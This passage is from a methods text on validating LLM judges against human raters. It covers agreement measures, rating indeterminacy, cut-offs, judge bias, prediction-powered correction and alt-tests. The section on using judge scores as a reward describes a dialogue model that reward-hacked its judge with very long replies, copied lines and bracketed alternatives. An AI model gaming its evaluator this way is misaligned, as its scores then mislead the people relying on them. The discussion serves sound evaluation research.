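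Changing the procedure can have a large effect even when the raters are similar. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Question | Guidance | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 0.20 |
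| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 0.15 |

Fleiss' κ measures agreement among more than two raters, corrected for chance. The detailed guidelines raised agreement, since asking about "criteria" with only a short definition left it as low as asking for personal feelings. A κ of 0.78 shows that people can apply these guidelines consistently, but not that the guidelines define hate speech well.

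The annotation procedure can also affect the ratings. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared an ordinary procedure with one designed to draw on annotators' own experience. The 60 annotators who followed the experience-based procedure gave higher harm ratings than the 44 who followed the ordinary one (3.12 against 2.78), and their labels for the same item varied more. They also differed in which group of people they thought a text targeted.

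A validation report should state who the raters were, what instructions they had, and whether they discussed or revised their scores. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether a difference between two judges' correlations reflects the quality of the judges or the use of different rater panels.

### A reply with two defensible scores

Even careful raters with the same instructions can reasonably give an item different scores. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* describes two causes, ambiguity and vagueness. An item is ambiguous if there isn't enough context to infer what the speaker intends, and a task is vague if its central concept is poorly defined. Both could easily affect ratings of intentionality.

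Suppose a colleague says, "Some of us are going for a drink after work," and the reply to be rated is "I have to be up at five." If the person replying wants to decline, the reply is a polite refusal and might deserve a 4 for intentionality. If they would like to come for an hour, it gives the wrong impression and might deserve a 2. Raters can't tell from the conversation which reading is right.

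Of ten raters, say that two would accept only a 2, two would accept only a 4, and six consider both scores reasonable. If they may give just one score, five of those six give the speaker the benefit of the doubt and choose 4:

| | Score of 2 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who choose it when allowed one score | 3 | 7 |
| Raters who accept it when allowed several | 8 | 8 |

A majority vote makes 4 the human reference, so a judge that answers 2 counts as wrong, even though as many raters would accept a 2 as would accept a 4. Reporting the split of 3 to 7 is better than reporting only the majority, but the same split could come from three raters who would accept only a 2 and seven who would accept only a 4. Those raters would disagree about the reply, whereas most raters in the example agree that it can be read either way.

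Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study this problem. They call the usual format forced choice, and they propose asking each rater for a response set, which contains every rating the rater considers reasonable. Leaving aside careless mistakes, which their model also covers, the two are related by

O = Fθ

Here θ is the share of raters with each response set, F is the probability of choosing each score from each set, and O is the resulting share of forced choices for each score. In the example, θ is 0.2 for "only 2", 0.2 for "only 4" and 0.6 for "both". Raters who accept both scores choose 4 with probability 5/6, so the share of 4s is 0.2 + 0.6 × 5/6, or 0.7. Many different values of θ lead to the same O, so researchers can't recover the response sets from forced choices alone.

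To compare a judge with people, Guerdan and colleagues also ask the judge for a response set several times per item. For each score, they square the difference between the judge's and the raters' acceptance rates, then add up the squares. On this reply, the raters' acceptance rate is 0.8 for both 2 and 4. A judge that always accepts both scores has an error of (1 − 0.8)² + (1 − 0.8)² = 0.08. A judge that always accepts only the 4 has an error of (0 − 0.8)² + (1 − 0.8)² = 0.68, although it matches the majority vote.

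This can change which judge a researcher selects. For example, a test set might have four items like the reply above and six with only one acceptable score. Judge A gives the ambiguous replies a 2 and scores all six clear items correctly. Judge B gives the ambiguous replies a 4 but gets two clear items wrong.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority vote | 60% | 80% |
| Average share of raters who accept the judge's score | 92% | 72% |

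A researcher who relies on the majority vote would choose Judge B, even though it made the only two mistakes that every rater would recognise.

### What the experiments found

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. They selected judges using various agreement measures, then checked how well those judges filtered out undesirable texts and estimated how common a property is. Judges selected with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets.

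An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), shows how differently models handle doubtful cases. For fluency in SummEval, the probability that a model would also accept the positive rating after choosing the negative one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models. On the same task, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one measure based on forced choices, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many texts were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead would have increased the error in that estimate by 28 percentage points.

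The human ratings in these experiments are partly hypothetical because the datasets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people would have accepted a second rating, and tried a range of values based on how the models behaved. When the assumed probability was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best measure based on forced choices performed nearly as well as response sets. The 31% figure is also the largest loss, not a typical one. How much response sets would improve a particular validation therefore depends on how often its raters would accept a second rating.

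People often accept several options when allowed to. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants whether each of three chatbot replies to a prompt was acceptable. Three participants judged each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, at least two replies were acceptable to a majority, so picking one winner would discard a reply that most raters approved.

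Chua and colleagues interpret this as evidence of several coexisting points of view, but the 79% doesn't establish that. Participants accepted 65% of all replies, and if each had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved replies. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of coexisting views, since some discarded replies reflected coherent local or cultural perspectives.

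Researchers don't need response sets for every item. Guerdan and colleagues found that about 100 ratings in both formats were enough to estimate how people choose between acceptable options, and that applying this estimate to the remaining forced choices worked almost as well as having full response sets. Asking about each option separately encourages people to consider all of them, so *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) had annotators answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each possible label of an image instead of ticking all that applied. A five-point scale would need five questions per dimension, which would be tedious for a large sample but manageable for 100 items.

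The simplest remedy is often to remove the ambiguity by adding a rule to the rubric. Raters could score the most natural reading of a reply, or give a 3 whenever the speaker's purpose depends on missing information. Both people and the judge would then have a rule for scoring replies such as "I have to be up at five".

### A shared signal or different perspectives

Removing ambiguity makes sense only if the researcher wants one answer per item. Omar and colleagues distinguish between using human ratings to recover a signal that the raters share and using them to represent the raters' different perspectives. Röttger and colleagues similarly distinguish prescriptive annotation, in which everyone applies one specified standard, from descriptive annotation, in which people give their own opinions. They argue that researchers should choose one in advance, because data collected without a clear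 choice tends to serve neither purpose well.

A reward for intentionality needs one number per reply, so Gandhi and colleagues needed a shared signal. For this purpose, raters and judge should have the same detailed definition, and disagreement between raters is a reason to look for mistakes or gaps in the guidelines. Raters can discuss difficult items, but they should first score them independently so that the researcher can measure reliability. The researcher should also check that the final human scores vary with intentionality, for example by including some replies that deliberately miss the speaker's point.

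A researcher who wants to represent different perspectives has to decide whose perspectives matter and recruit enough people from each group. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinions about a single item takes dozens or even hundreds of raters. They cite one study that collected toxicity ratings from 641 people but could cover only 15 texts. Low agreement in this kind of study may reflect real differences of opinion rather than a fault, and pressing raters to reach a consensus would remove the differences the study was meant to record.

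Researchers should then compare the judge with each group separately, or with the full distribution of ratings, because a pooled comparison mostly reflects the largest group. In a simulation by Omar and colleagues, a judge that followed the smaller of two groups rarely passed their replacement test when the larger group dominated the pool. They offer a variant that tests each group separately. They also point out that a judge that makes the ratings more uniform than people's is undesirable for this purpose, because it hides the variation.

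SummEval's crowdworkers might be the right panel for learning what ordinary readers think of a summary, but we would first need to find out why the crowdworkers' ratings were unrelated to which system wrote the summary. The experts would still be better at finding factual errors.

A language model could sometimes estimate a group's average opinion more accurately than a few of its members can, because the members' errors may be correlated. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) divides the error of such estimates into bias, variance and the correlation between raters' errors. Correlated errors limit the benefit of averaging: if any two raters' errors correlate at 0.3, averaging ten raters reduces the variance to 37% of a single rater's, and no number of raters can reduce it below 30%. The paper also identifies conditions in which human annotators keep an advantage. Testing the model requires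 ratings from many members, because the average of three or four may be further from the group's opinion than the model's estimate is.

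## What a cut-off permits: reporting, statistical comparison and training

After measuring a judge's agreement with a suitable panel, a researcher has to decide whether the agreement is good enough. Researchers often use a fixed cut-off. Gandhi and colleagues in effect used 0.5, since they kept the two dimensions above it and dropped intentionality, at 0.34. They don't explain why the cut-off should be 0.5, and the usual conventions don't justify it either.

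### Where the cut-offs come from

Cohen (1992), in *A Power Primer*, labelled correlations of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50 small, medium and large. The labels were meant to help psychologists plan studies when they couldn't say how strong a relationship to expect. They could pick a label and look up how many people to test. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation, they needed 85 people if it was medium and 28 if it was large. Cohen intended a medium effect to be one that a careful observer could see with the naked eye, and acknowledged that the definitions were subjective.

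These labels also describe relationships between different things. IQ and school grades, for example, correlate at about 0.5, which is near the top of the usual range for two different psychological variables. A judge and a panel are supposed to measure the same thing, and two tests of the same ability usually correlate much more strongly, so 0.5 is mediocre for two ratings of the same reply.

The usual bands for κ come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They called values from 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They also called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted 149 patients from Winnipeg and 69 from New Orleans into four classes, from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis.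 The neurologists chose the same class for 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients, giving κ values of about 0.21 and 0.30. Both values count as "fair", but few patients would accept so little agreement about their diagnosis.

*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics text from the University of York, lists these bands alongside a slightly adapted version and warns that what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment is used.

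Some researchers use a cut-off much higher than 0.5. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges and required a correlation of at least 0.80, which 36 of them reached. It didn't treat that correlation as sufficient, and nine of the 36 failed a second test based on κ.

Any fixed cut-off also does not account for noise in the human ratings. If each item has one rating with a reliability of 0.45, even a perfect judge can only reach a correlation of 0.67, so a cut-off of 0.80 would reject every judge. On 50 items, sampling error would also put a judge with a true correlation of 0.40 above a cut-off of 0.5 about one time in five, and a judge with a true correlation of 0.60 below it about one time in six.

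### Reporting an average or a ranking

The required correlation depends on what the researcher will do with the scores. If a paper reports that a chatbot averages 3.5 for intentionality, a high correlation does little to support that number, because it doesn't show whether the judge is too strict, as Claude was with the managers' business decisions. To support an average, the researcher has to check the judge's strictness or correct for it.

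Ranking chatbots is less demanding, because the judge's random errors largely cancel when its scores are averaged. Landesberg accepts that pooled correlations can still be suitable for comparing models across many prompts. But scoring more replies doesn't remove a judge's bias towards one chatbot's style.

### How a good judge produces false findings

This bias can cause false positives in statistical tests. Researchers often validate a judge, report "substantial agreement", and then treat its scores as human ratings when testing whether two conditions differ. Arawjo simulated this practice with many kinds of judge error. When the conditions didn't differ, tests on raw judge scores still gave a significant result 15% to 17% of the time on average, instead of the intended 5%.

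Arawjo found that the risk on five-point ratings was highest when agreement was around 0.80 to 0.90 for most of the coefficients, including quadratic-weighted κ and the ICC. The risk returned to normal only when agreement was above 0.99.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose two versions of a chatbot are equally good, but one writes longer replies and the judge gives length some credit. This adds 0.3 standard deviations to that version's scores. The judge also makes random errors. If each version has n replies and the human ratings have a variance of 1, the expected test statistic is

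z = 0.3 / √[2(1 + e²) / n]

where e² is the variance of the random errors. The result is significant if z, plus or minus chance, exceeds 1.96. With 200 replies per version:

| Judge's correlation with people | Standard deviation of random errors | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.18 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 32% |
| 0.7 | 1.01 | 56% |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 78% |

The bias is the same in every row, but it becomes easier to detect as the random errors shrink and the correlation rises. The test then correctly detects a difference in the judge's scores between the versions, but the researcher wrongly concludes that the replies themselves differ. The bias hardly affects the correlation, which would be 0.99 if the judge made no random errors.

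More data makes this kind of false positive more likely. With 1,000 replies per version, the judge with a correlation of 0.5 would produce one 92% of the time. Researchers who use judge scores tend to have large samples because the scores are cheap.

In the example, the risk keeps rising with the correlation, and Arawjo found the same for continuous scores. On a five-point scale, rounding removes the risk once the correlation is high enough. If a reply deserves a 3 and the judge's bias is 0.3 points, a judge with almost no random error produces 3.3, which rounds to 3, the same score people give. With somewhat more random error, some replies round up to 4, more often in the favoured condition. On a seven-point scale, half a point is a smaller part of the spread, so less error is enough to push a reply up to the next score, and the risk peaks at agreement of 0.92 to 0.95.

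For yes-or-no labels, a higher κ means a lower risk of false positives, but the risk isn't negligible. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a κ of 0.81 still gave false positives about 37% of the time.

These errors come from a bias that differs between conditions, not from high agreement. When Arawjo simulated judges with random errors but no bias, the false positive rate stayed at 5% whatever the agreement. A bias that applies equally to both conditions cancels out in a comparison. A single agreement figure for the whole sample can't rule out a bias that differs between conditions.

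Arawjo also shows the problem with real data from 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. Trained raters had scored all of them, and their scores didn't differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Six language models from six providers also scored the essays, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, quadratic-weighted κ with the human raters was 0.66, or "substantial" on the scale of Landis and Koch. But a test on the models' scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), with three of the six pairs of topics differing. On a five-point scale, the models had overrated essays about being busy by 0.15 points and underrated those about distance learning by 0.06, and these small errors were enough to make the topics differ significantly.

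A judge's bias can also hide a real difference. In a constructed example, Arawjo gave one version of a feedback tool a true advantage of 1.5 points out of 25 and the judge a bias toward length that almost exactly cancelled it. The judge's scores showed no difference between the versions, although their ICC with human scores was 0.83.

### Using human ratings to correct the judge

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the human ratings in the final analysis instead of setting them aside after validation. The judge scores every item, people rate a random sample, and the researcher combines the two. For an average, the estimate is

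human mean on rated items + λ × (judge's mean on unrated items − judge's mean on rated items)

The weight λ runs from 0, which ignores the judge, to 1. Suppose a judge has scored 1,000 replies and people have rated 50 of them. On those 50, people average 4.0 and the judge averages 3.6. On the other 950, the judge averages 3.5. If λ is 1, the estimate is 4.0 + (3.5 − 3.6) = 3.9. The judge's strictness has no effect because it lowers both of the judge's averages equally. The judge's scores lower the estimate by 0.1 only because the judge rated the 50 replies slightly higher than the rest.

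To compare two conditions, the researcher makes this correction separately in each. This cancels a bias towards one condition, just as it cancels strictness, even if the researcher doesn't suspect that the judge gives longer text higher scores.

The uncertainty of the corrected estimate depends mostly on the number of human ratings. When Arawjo corrected the essay comparison, the difference between topics was no longer significant (p = 0.31). The corrected test found a difference in 5% of 300 random samples of 30 essays per topic. The uncorrected test would have found one every time, since it doesn't depend on which essays people rated.

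The rated items have to be a random sample. If people rate only the replies that look suspicious, the judge's errors on those replies may differ from its errors elsewhere. In Arawjo's simulations with random samples, the nine corrected tests had average false positive rates of 4.4% to 5.3%. With non-random samples, one test's rate reached 59% in the worst case. Researchers also have to tune the judge on data outside the rated sample.

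PPI corrects the judge towards the panel's ratings, whatever those ratings measure. Using it with SummEval's crowdworkers would give an accurate estimate of their average rating, but that would be of little use to a researcher who wanted the experts' opinion.

### How many human ratings a judge is worth

A judge's correlation with people determines how much it adds to the human ratings. If the correlation is ρ, the judge can predict a share ρ² of the variance in human ratings. The researcher can average the predictable part over all N items but the rest over only the N_lab items that people rated. With the best choice of λ, the variance of the estimate is therefore

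σ² × [ρ² / N + (1 − ρ²) / N_lab]

where σ² is the variance of the human ratings. A study with human ratings alone would need this many of them to be equally precise:

N_eff = N_lab / [1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab / N)]

If 50 of 1,000 items have human ratings, a judge whose scores correlate at 0.34 with those ratings raises the effective sample size from 50 to about 56. Even an unlimited number of judge scores would leave it below 57.

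*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) addresses the opposite question of how many human reviews a study still needs if it also has a judge. It uses the same formula, rearranged. The last column of the table below applies it to a study that has 2,000 judge scores and would need 200 human reviews without a judge.

| Correlation | ρ² | Effective size of 50 ratings among 1,000 items | Reviews needed instead of 200 |
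|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.12 | 56 | 179 |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 62 | 163 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 66 | 154 |
| 0.63 | 0.40 | 81 | 125 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 128 | 77 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 217 | 41 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for estimating averages. A judge reduces the number of human ratings needed by a share of about ρ², where ρ is its correlation with human ratings, so a judge that explains half the variance roughly halves the number needed. Because the correlation is squared, improving a judge from 0.80 to 0.90 saves more ratings than improving it from 0.34 to 0.50.

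Arawjo and Kim draw different conclusions from this arithmetic. Arawjo advises researchers to aim for a ρ² of at least 0.4, the level at which the judge increases the effective size of the human sample by about half, and to discard a judge below 0.2. Kim argues that agreement doesn't have to be high, because even a modest correlation saves some human reviews.

A judge with a correlation of 0.34 isn't worth using by Arawjo's rule, but by Kim's reasoning it would save 21 reviews out of 200. If each review takes a doctor half an hour, that saves more than ten hours. The researcher has to weigh this saving against the work of building the judge and running it 2,000 times.

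The size of the human sample also matters. Both formulas assume that the researcher knows the best value of λ, the weight given to the judge's scores, but in practice the researcher must estimate it from the same human ratings. With only 15 to 50 ratings, a poor estimate can make the result worse than using the human ratings alone. Setting λ to 1 instead of estimating it is especially risky with a weak judge. If the correlation is 0.34 and the human and judge scores have equal spread, this would make 50 ratings only as informative as 36. The judge would need a correlation above about 0.53 to improve on the human ratings alone.

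Arawjo's rule is therefore sensible for the small samples it was designed for, and Kim's argument is stronger for studies with hundreds of expert reviews. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human ratings per condition, and the accompanying software does not make the correction with fewer than 15. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* found that its formulas became inaccurate with fewer than 20.

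Both approaches need an estimate of ρ² in advance, and small pilot studies estimate it badly. In a pilot of 50 items, a correlation of 0.34 has an interval from 0.07 to 0.56, which corresponds to an effective sample size between 50 and 71. For a correlation of 0.50 in a pilot of the same size, ρ² could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.46, so the same judge could fall on either side of both of Arawjo's thresholds. Kim warns that overestimating ρ² leads to too few human reviews, and suggests planning with a deliberately low value.

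Noise in the human ratings also limits the gain, because ρ² can't exceed their reliability. If a single rating of intentionality had a reliability of 0.45, even a perfect judge would only raise the effective sample size from 50 to about 87.

The relevant correlation also depends on the comparison. For two separate groups of replies, it is the correlation between human and judge ratings within each group. If two versions of a chatbot answer the same prompts, it is the correlation across prompts between the difference in their human ratings and the difference in their judge ratings. Either can be well below the pooled correlation that papers usually report.

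Kim also shows how to divide human reviews between types of item. Suppose a judge's ρ² is 0.8 on one half of 1,000 items and 0.3 on the other, and the researcher wants the precision that 200 human reviews alone would give. The design with the fewest reviews has 33 in the first half and 61 in the second. Such a division usually needs only slightly fewer reviews than an even one, though. The reduction reached 12.9% when ρ² was 0.8 for one type and 0.1 for the other, and was barely 2% for 0.6 and 0.3.

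### What happened when the scores became a reward

Gandhi and colleagues used a judge for a more demanding purpose, training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to write the next line of a DailyDialog conversation. For each conversation, the model wrote 16 candidate replies, and the judge, a second copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, compared each one with what the person actually said. The reward was the sum of the judge's scores for semantic similarity and information completeness, each scaled to between 0 and 1. Training then made the better-scoring candidates more likely and the others less likely.

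The researchers trained one version that replied directly and another that wrote out its reasoning first. They trained two more versions without a judge, by making the real human replies more probable. They then measured the log-probability that each model gave to real replies it hadn't seen, where values closer to zero are better. Two annotators also compared 100 of each model's replies with the real ones, without knowing which was which.

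| Training | Final reward (maximum 2) | Mean log-probability of real replies | Wins against real replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's scores, no reasoning | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0 |
| Judge's scores, with reasoning | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0 |
| Real replies, no reasoning | – | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Real replies, with reasoning | – | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose steadily during training while the model got worse at the task. The version with reasoning received the higher reward but did far worse on log-probability.

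A lower log-probability isn't conclusive by itself. A model that learned to give one excellent reply to each conversation would also find most other replies improbable, including good ones. But the annotators' choices rule out this explanation. The untrained model won more than a third of its comparisons, and after training with the judge it won none, a difference much too large to be chance. (The gap between the two versions trained on real replies, 47.25% and 49.75%, could easily be chance.)

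The judge-trained models had learned to write very long replies, repeat details of the conversation, ask needless questions, copy recent lines word for word, and offer several alternative replies in brackets. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of these tricks and tried a reward based on length, but the model learned others.

Some of the tricks may not have exploited any error by the judge. The model writes without seeing the real reply, so a long answer that covers several possibilities is more likely to include what the person said. A careful human rater might also score it highly for completeness and still find it a strange thing to say. Validation tests whether a judge can measure a dimension, but not whether a model should maximise it.

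### Sixteen replies to the same conversation

In training, each candidate's reward counts only relative to the average of the 16, so anything that raises or lowers all their scores together has no effect. But part of the correlation in the validation may reflect agreement about which conversations are easy to continue.

Differences between conversations can account for a large part of the pooled correlation. If three quarters of the variance in both the human and the judge scores lies between conversations, and the two sets of conversation averages correlate at 0.67, the pooled correlation would be 0.50 even if the judge couldn't rank replies to the same conversation at all.

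In Landesberg's data, where the correlation within prompts was 0.27, the judge picked the best of four replies 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. Landesberg studied selection from a fixed set of replies, not training, but training depends on the same comparisons.

Weak ranking alone would probably not have made the model worse, however. If scores are roughly normal and have no ties, a judge with a within-conversation correlation of 0.27 that picks the best of 16 replies will on average choose one about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean by its own scores and about 0.5 above by human ratings, which is still an improvement. Replies can get worse while the judge's scores rise only if the relationship between those scores and human ratings changes during training.

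### Replies unlike the ones people rated

A correlation measures how closely the judge agrees with human raters on replies like those in the validation sample. Training against the judge changes the replies in whatever way raises its score.

Suppose a judge's score is a reply's true quality plus 0.05 for every word beyond 15. Among ordinary replies, quality has a standard deviation of 1 and length a standard deviation of 10 words, and the two are unrelated. The length bonus then has a standard deviation of only 0.5, and the judge's scores correlate with true quality at 0.89, so the judge would pass almost any cut-off. But a 200-word monologue gains more than nine points, which no difference in quality could offset. Once training produces such monologues, the judge gives its highest scores to replies that people dislike.

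A correlation measured before training can't rule out such a weakness, however large the validation sample, because the replies that would reveal it don't exist yet. Researchers can instead have people rate new replies at intervals during training, and stop when the judge's scores rise but the human ratings don't.

They can also limit how far the model moves from its starting point. Gandhi and colleagues penalized this movement only lightly, with a weight given as 0.001 in the main text and 0.01 in the appendix. They also allowed replies of up to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, although the dataset consists of short everyday remarks.

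### A judge chosen for agreeing with another judge

The correlations with human ratings belonged to Claude, while the rewards came from Qwen, which Gandhi and colleagues accepted because its scores correlated above 0.5 with Claude's. Correlation doesn't carry over in this way. If people correlate with Claude at a and Claude correlates with Qwen at b, the correlation between people and Qwen can lie anywhere within

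ab ± √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

When a and b are both 0.5, the correlation between Qwen and people can fall anywhere within 0.25 ± 0.75, or from −0.5 to 1. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two sets of scores, with each set treated as a direction in space, so 0.5 corresponds to 60 degrees. If Claude's scores are 60 degrees from people's and Qwen's are another 60 degrees in the same direction, Qwen's are 120 degrees from people's, and the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5.

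In a less extreme case, people might score only how close a reply is in meaning to the real one, while Qwen scores only length and Claude gives equal weight to both. If closeness in meaning and length are unrelated, Claude's scores correlate at 0.71 with both people's and Qwen's, but the correlation between Qwen's scores and people's is zero.

A correlation as low as −0.5 between Qwen's scores and the human ratings is unlikely for two language models working from the same definitions. If Qwen's scores were related to the human ratings only through what they shared with Claude's, the correlation would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. When Claude's correlation with the human ratings is 0.5, Qwen's is guaranteed to be positive only if Qwen correlates with Claude above 0.87. Qwen had already scored the 50 human-rated samples, so the simplest solution was to correlate its scores with the human ratings directly.

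Gandhi and colleagues report that the model's tricks were less effective against Claude, so choosing Qwen probably made the problem worse. But the model developed those tricks while training on Qwen's scores. If it had trained on Claude's scores, it would have had thousands of chances to develop tricks that worked on Claude.

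## Tests of whether a judge can replace a human annotator

A fixed cut-off can't show whether a judge is as good as another person, because it doesn't take into account how well another person would do. Suppose the human reference for intentionality had been the average of two people's ratings. If a single rating had a reliability of 0.27, a third person's ratings would correlate with that average at about 0.34, the same as Claude's. If the reliability were 0.45, the third person's correlation would be about 0.53, and Claude would be the worse rater.

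In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) found that GPT-4o could replace a human annotator on a collection of prompts rated for quality, but not on SummEval's summaries. Yet its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.54 on the summaries and 0.47 on the prompts, and they set a more lenient standard for the summaries. The annotators correlated with each other at 0.74 on the summaries and only 0.41 on the prompts, so another person would have been much harder to match on the summaries.

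### Leaving out one annotator at a time

The Alternative Annotator Test, or alt-test, needs at least three human annotators who rate the same items. It leaves out each annotator in turn and checks whether that person or the judge comes closer to the others' ratings. The judge and the person therefore face the same comparison, unlike Claude and the managers in the study of business decisions.

For labels, closeness is the share of the other annotators who chose the same label. For scores, it is the root mean squared difference from the others' scores, where smaller is better. If three people score a reply 2, 4 and 5 and the judge gives it a 4, the comparisons are:

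| Score left out | Remaining scores | Person's distance | Judge's distance | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 5 | 2.55 | 0.71 | Judge |
| 4 | 2, 5 | 1.58 | 1.58 | Tie |
| 5 | 2, 4 | 2.24 | 1.41 | Judge |

For each annotator, ρ_judge is the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the annotator, and ρ_human is the share on which the annotator is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge beats the annotator if a paired t-test shows that

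ρ_judge > ρ_human − ε

The margin ε accounts for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers.

Suppose that on 100 items the judge is closer on 15, the annotator is closer on 20, and they tie on 65. Then ρ_judge is 0.80 and ρ_human is 0.85, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.06. With a margin of 0.2, the judge has to exceed 0.65. Its score is 2.5 standard errors above that (p = 0.007), so the test counts it as beating the annotator. With a margin of 0.1, the judge has to exceed 0.75, and its score is less than one standard error above that, so it doesn't beat the annotator. The judge is slightly worse than the annotator, and the result depends on how much lower a score the researcher will accept for a cheaper rating.

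The test runs once per annotator, which creates several chances of a false win. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, a standard correction, limits the expected share of false wins to 5%. The winning rate ω is the share of annotators that the judge beats after this correction, and the judge passes if ω is at least 0.5. With three annotators, it has to beat at least two. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) is a typical small application, with three graduate students and two sets of 74 and 72 questions.

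Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets and found at least one passing combination of model and prompt on nine of them. They recommend 50 to 100 items and say the t-test needs at least 30. But the results depended heavily on the margin. In an analysis of four models, nearly all passed on nearly every dataset with a margin above 0.3, and nearly all failed with a margin below 0.05. A researcher should therefore choose the margin before seeing the results and explain the choice.

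### A judge that always answers 5

The alt-test counts ties in the judge's favour, so it can accept a judge that gives every item the same score. On factual consistency in SummEval, the experts' majority score was 5 for 89% of the summaries. The remaining 11% are the only summaries on which a judge that always answers 5 can be further from the other experts than the left-out expert is. That share is well within the test's margin of 0.2, so the judge would pass without identifying any inconsistent summaries.

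Something like this happened with Mistral-v3, a small open model. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' scores across SummEval's four dimensions. Yet on average, for 62% of the items, its scores were at least as close to the remaining experts' scores as the left-out expert's were. No other model had a higher percentage. Mistral-v3 passed only on consistency, where it gave mostly 5s, as the experts did. The other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time.

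Calderon and colleagues see this partly as an advantage of their test, since Mistral's scores were close to the experts' scores and a correlation doesn't show that. This is reasonable if the goal is to reproduce typical scores, but a judge that filters out false summaries has to recognise the rare bad ones. For such cases, Calderon and colleagues propose weighting each item in inverse proportion to how common its majority label is, so that the rare low scores count as much in total as the many 5s.

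Picking the best of many judges inflates pass rates just as it inflates correlations. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) applied the alt-test to the grading of 631 German student answers. They tried 523 prompt configurations across 15 models, and models passed on 90 of 103 grading criteria. With so many attempts, some of these passes may be due to luck. If 20 inadequate judges each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time.

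### Replacing ratings within a panel

A researcher can replace one person's ratings with the judge's and see whether the panel still agrees as well as before. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) calls this a Statistical Turing Test. The test replaces all of one annotator's ratings, recalculates Krippendorff's α, and repeats this for every annotator. It uses bootstrap samples of the items to estimate how much the difference in α varies.

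The test requires evidence that the difference between the judge and human annotators is not too far from zero in either direction, so a small p-value indicates that the judge is similar to them. The judge passed on film ratings from MovieLens (p = 0.004) but not on political claims from PolitiFact (p = 0.155). The PolitiFact data were insufficient to show similarity, which doesn't prove that the judge differs from human annotators on those claims.

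The two-sided requirement suits studies meant to imitate human variation. It is a drawback for most other purposes, because a judge that raises the panel's agreement fails, just like one that lowers it.

Both tests also need the same people to rate many items, which is often impractical. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), each of the 288 annotators rated only ten pairs of texts. The alt-test compares the judge with each annotator separately, and ten pairs were too few to make those comparisons informative. The researchers therefore reported only the average share of cases in which the judge did at least as well as the annotator.

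Omar and colleagues, whose team includes all three creators of the alt-test, designed AltRA-Test for this situation. It treats the ratings of an item as interchangeable and works as follows:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the items.
2. For each item drawn, pick three of its human ratings at random, and calculate α for these all-human panels.
3. Replace one of the three ratings at random with the judge's, and calculate α for the mixed panels.
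4. Subtract the human α from the mixed α and add a margin.
5. Repeat this several hundred times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in more than 95% of the repetitions.

For panels of three, the margin is

ε = 0.1 × (1 − α_human)

The judge may increase the panel's disagreement, 1 − α, by at most 10%. This lets α drop by 0.01 when the human α is 0.90 and by 0.08 when it is 0.20, so the test is stricter on tasks where people agree well.

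### One swap by hand

Suppose three people say whether each of four replies serves the speaker's purpose, and the test happens to replace these ratings:

| Reply | Human panel | Replaced | Judge | Mixed panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes, yes, yes | yes | yes | yes, yes, yes |
| 2 | yes, yes, no | no | yes | yes, yes, yes |
| 3 | no, no, no | no | yes | no, no, yes |
| 4 | no, no, yes | no | no | no, no, yes |

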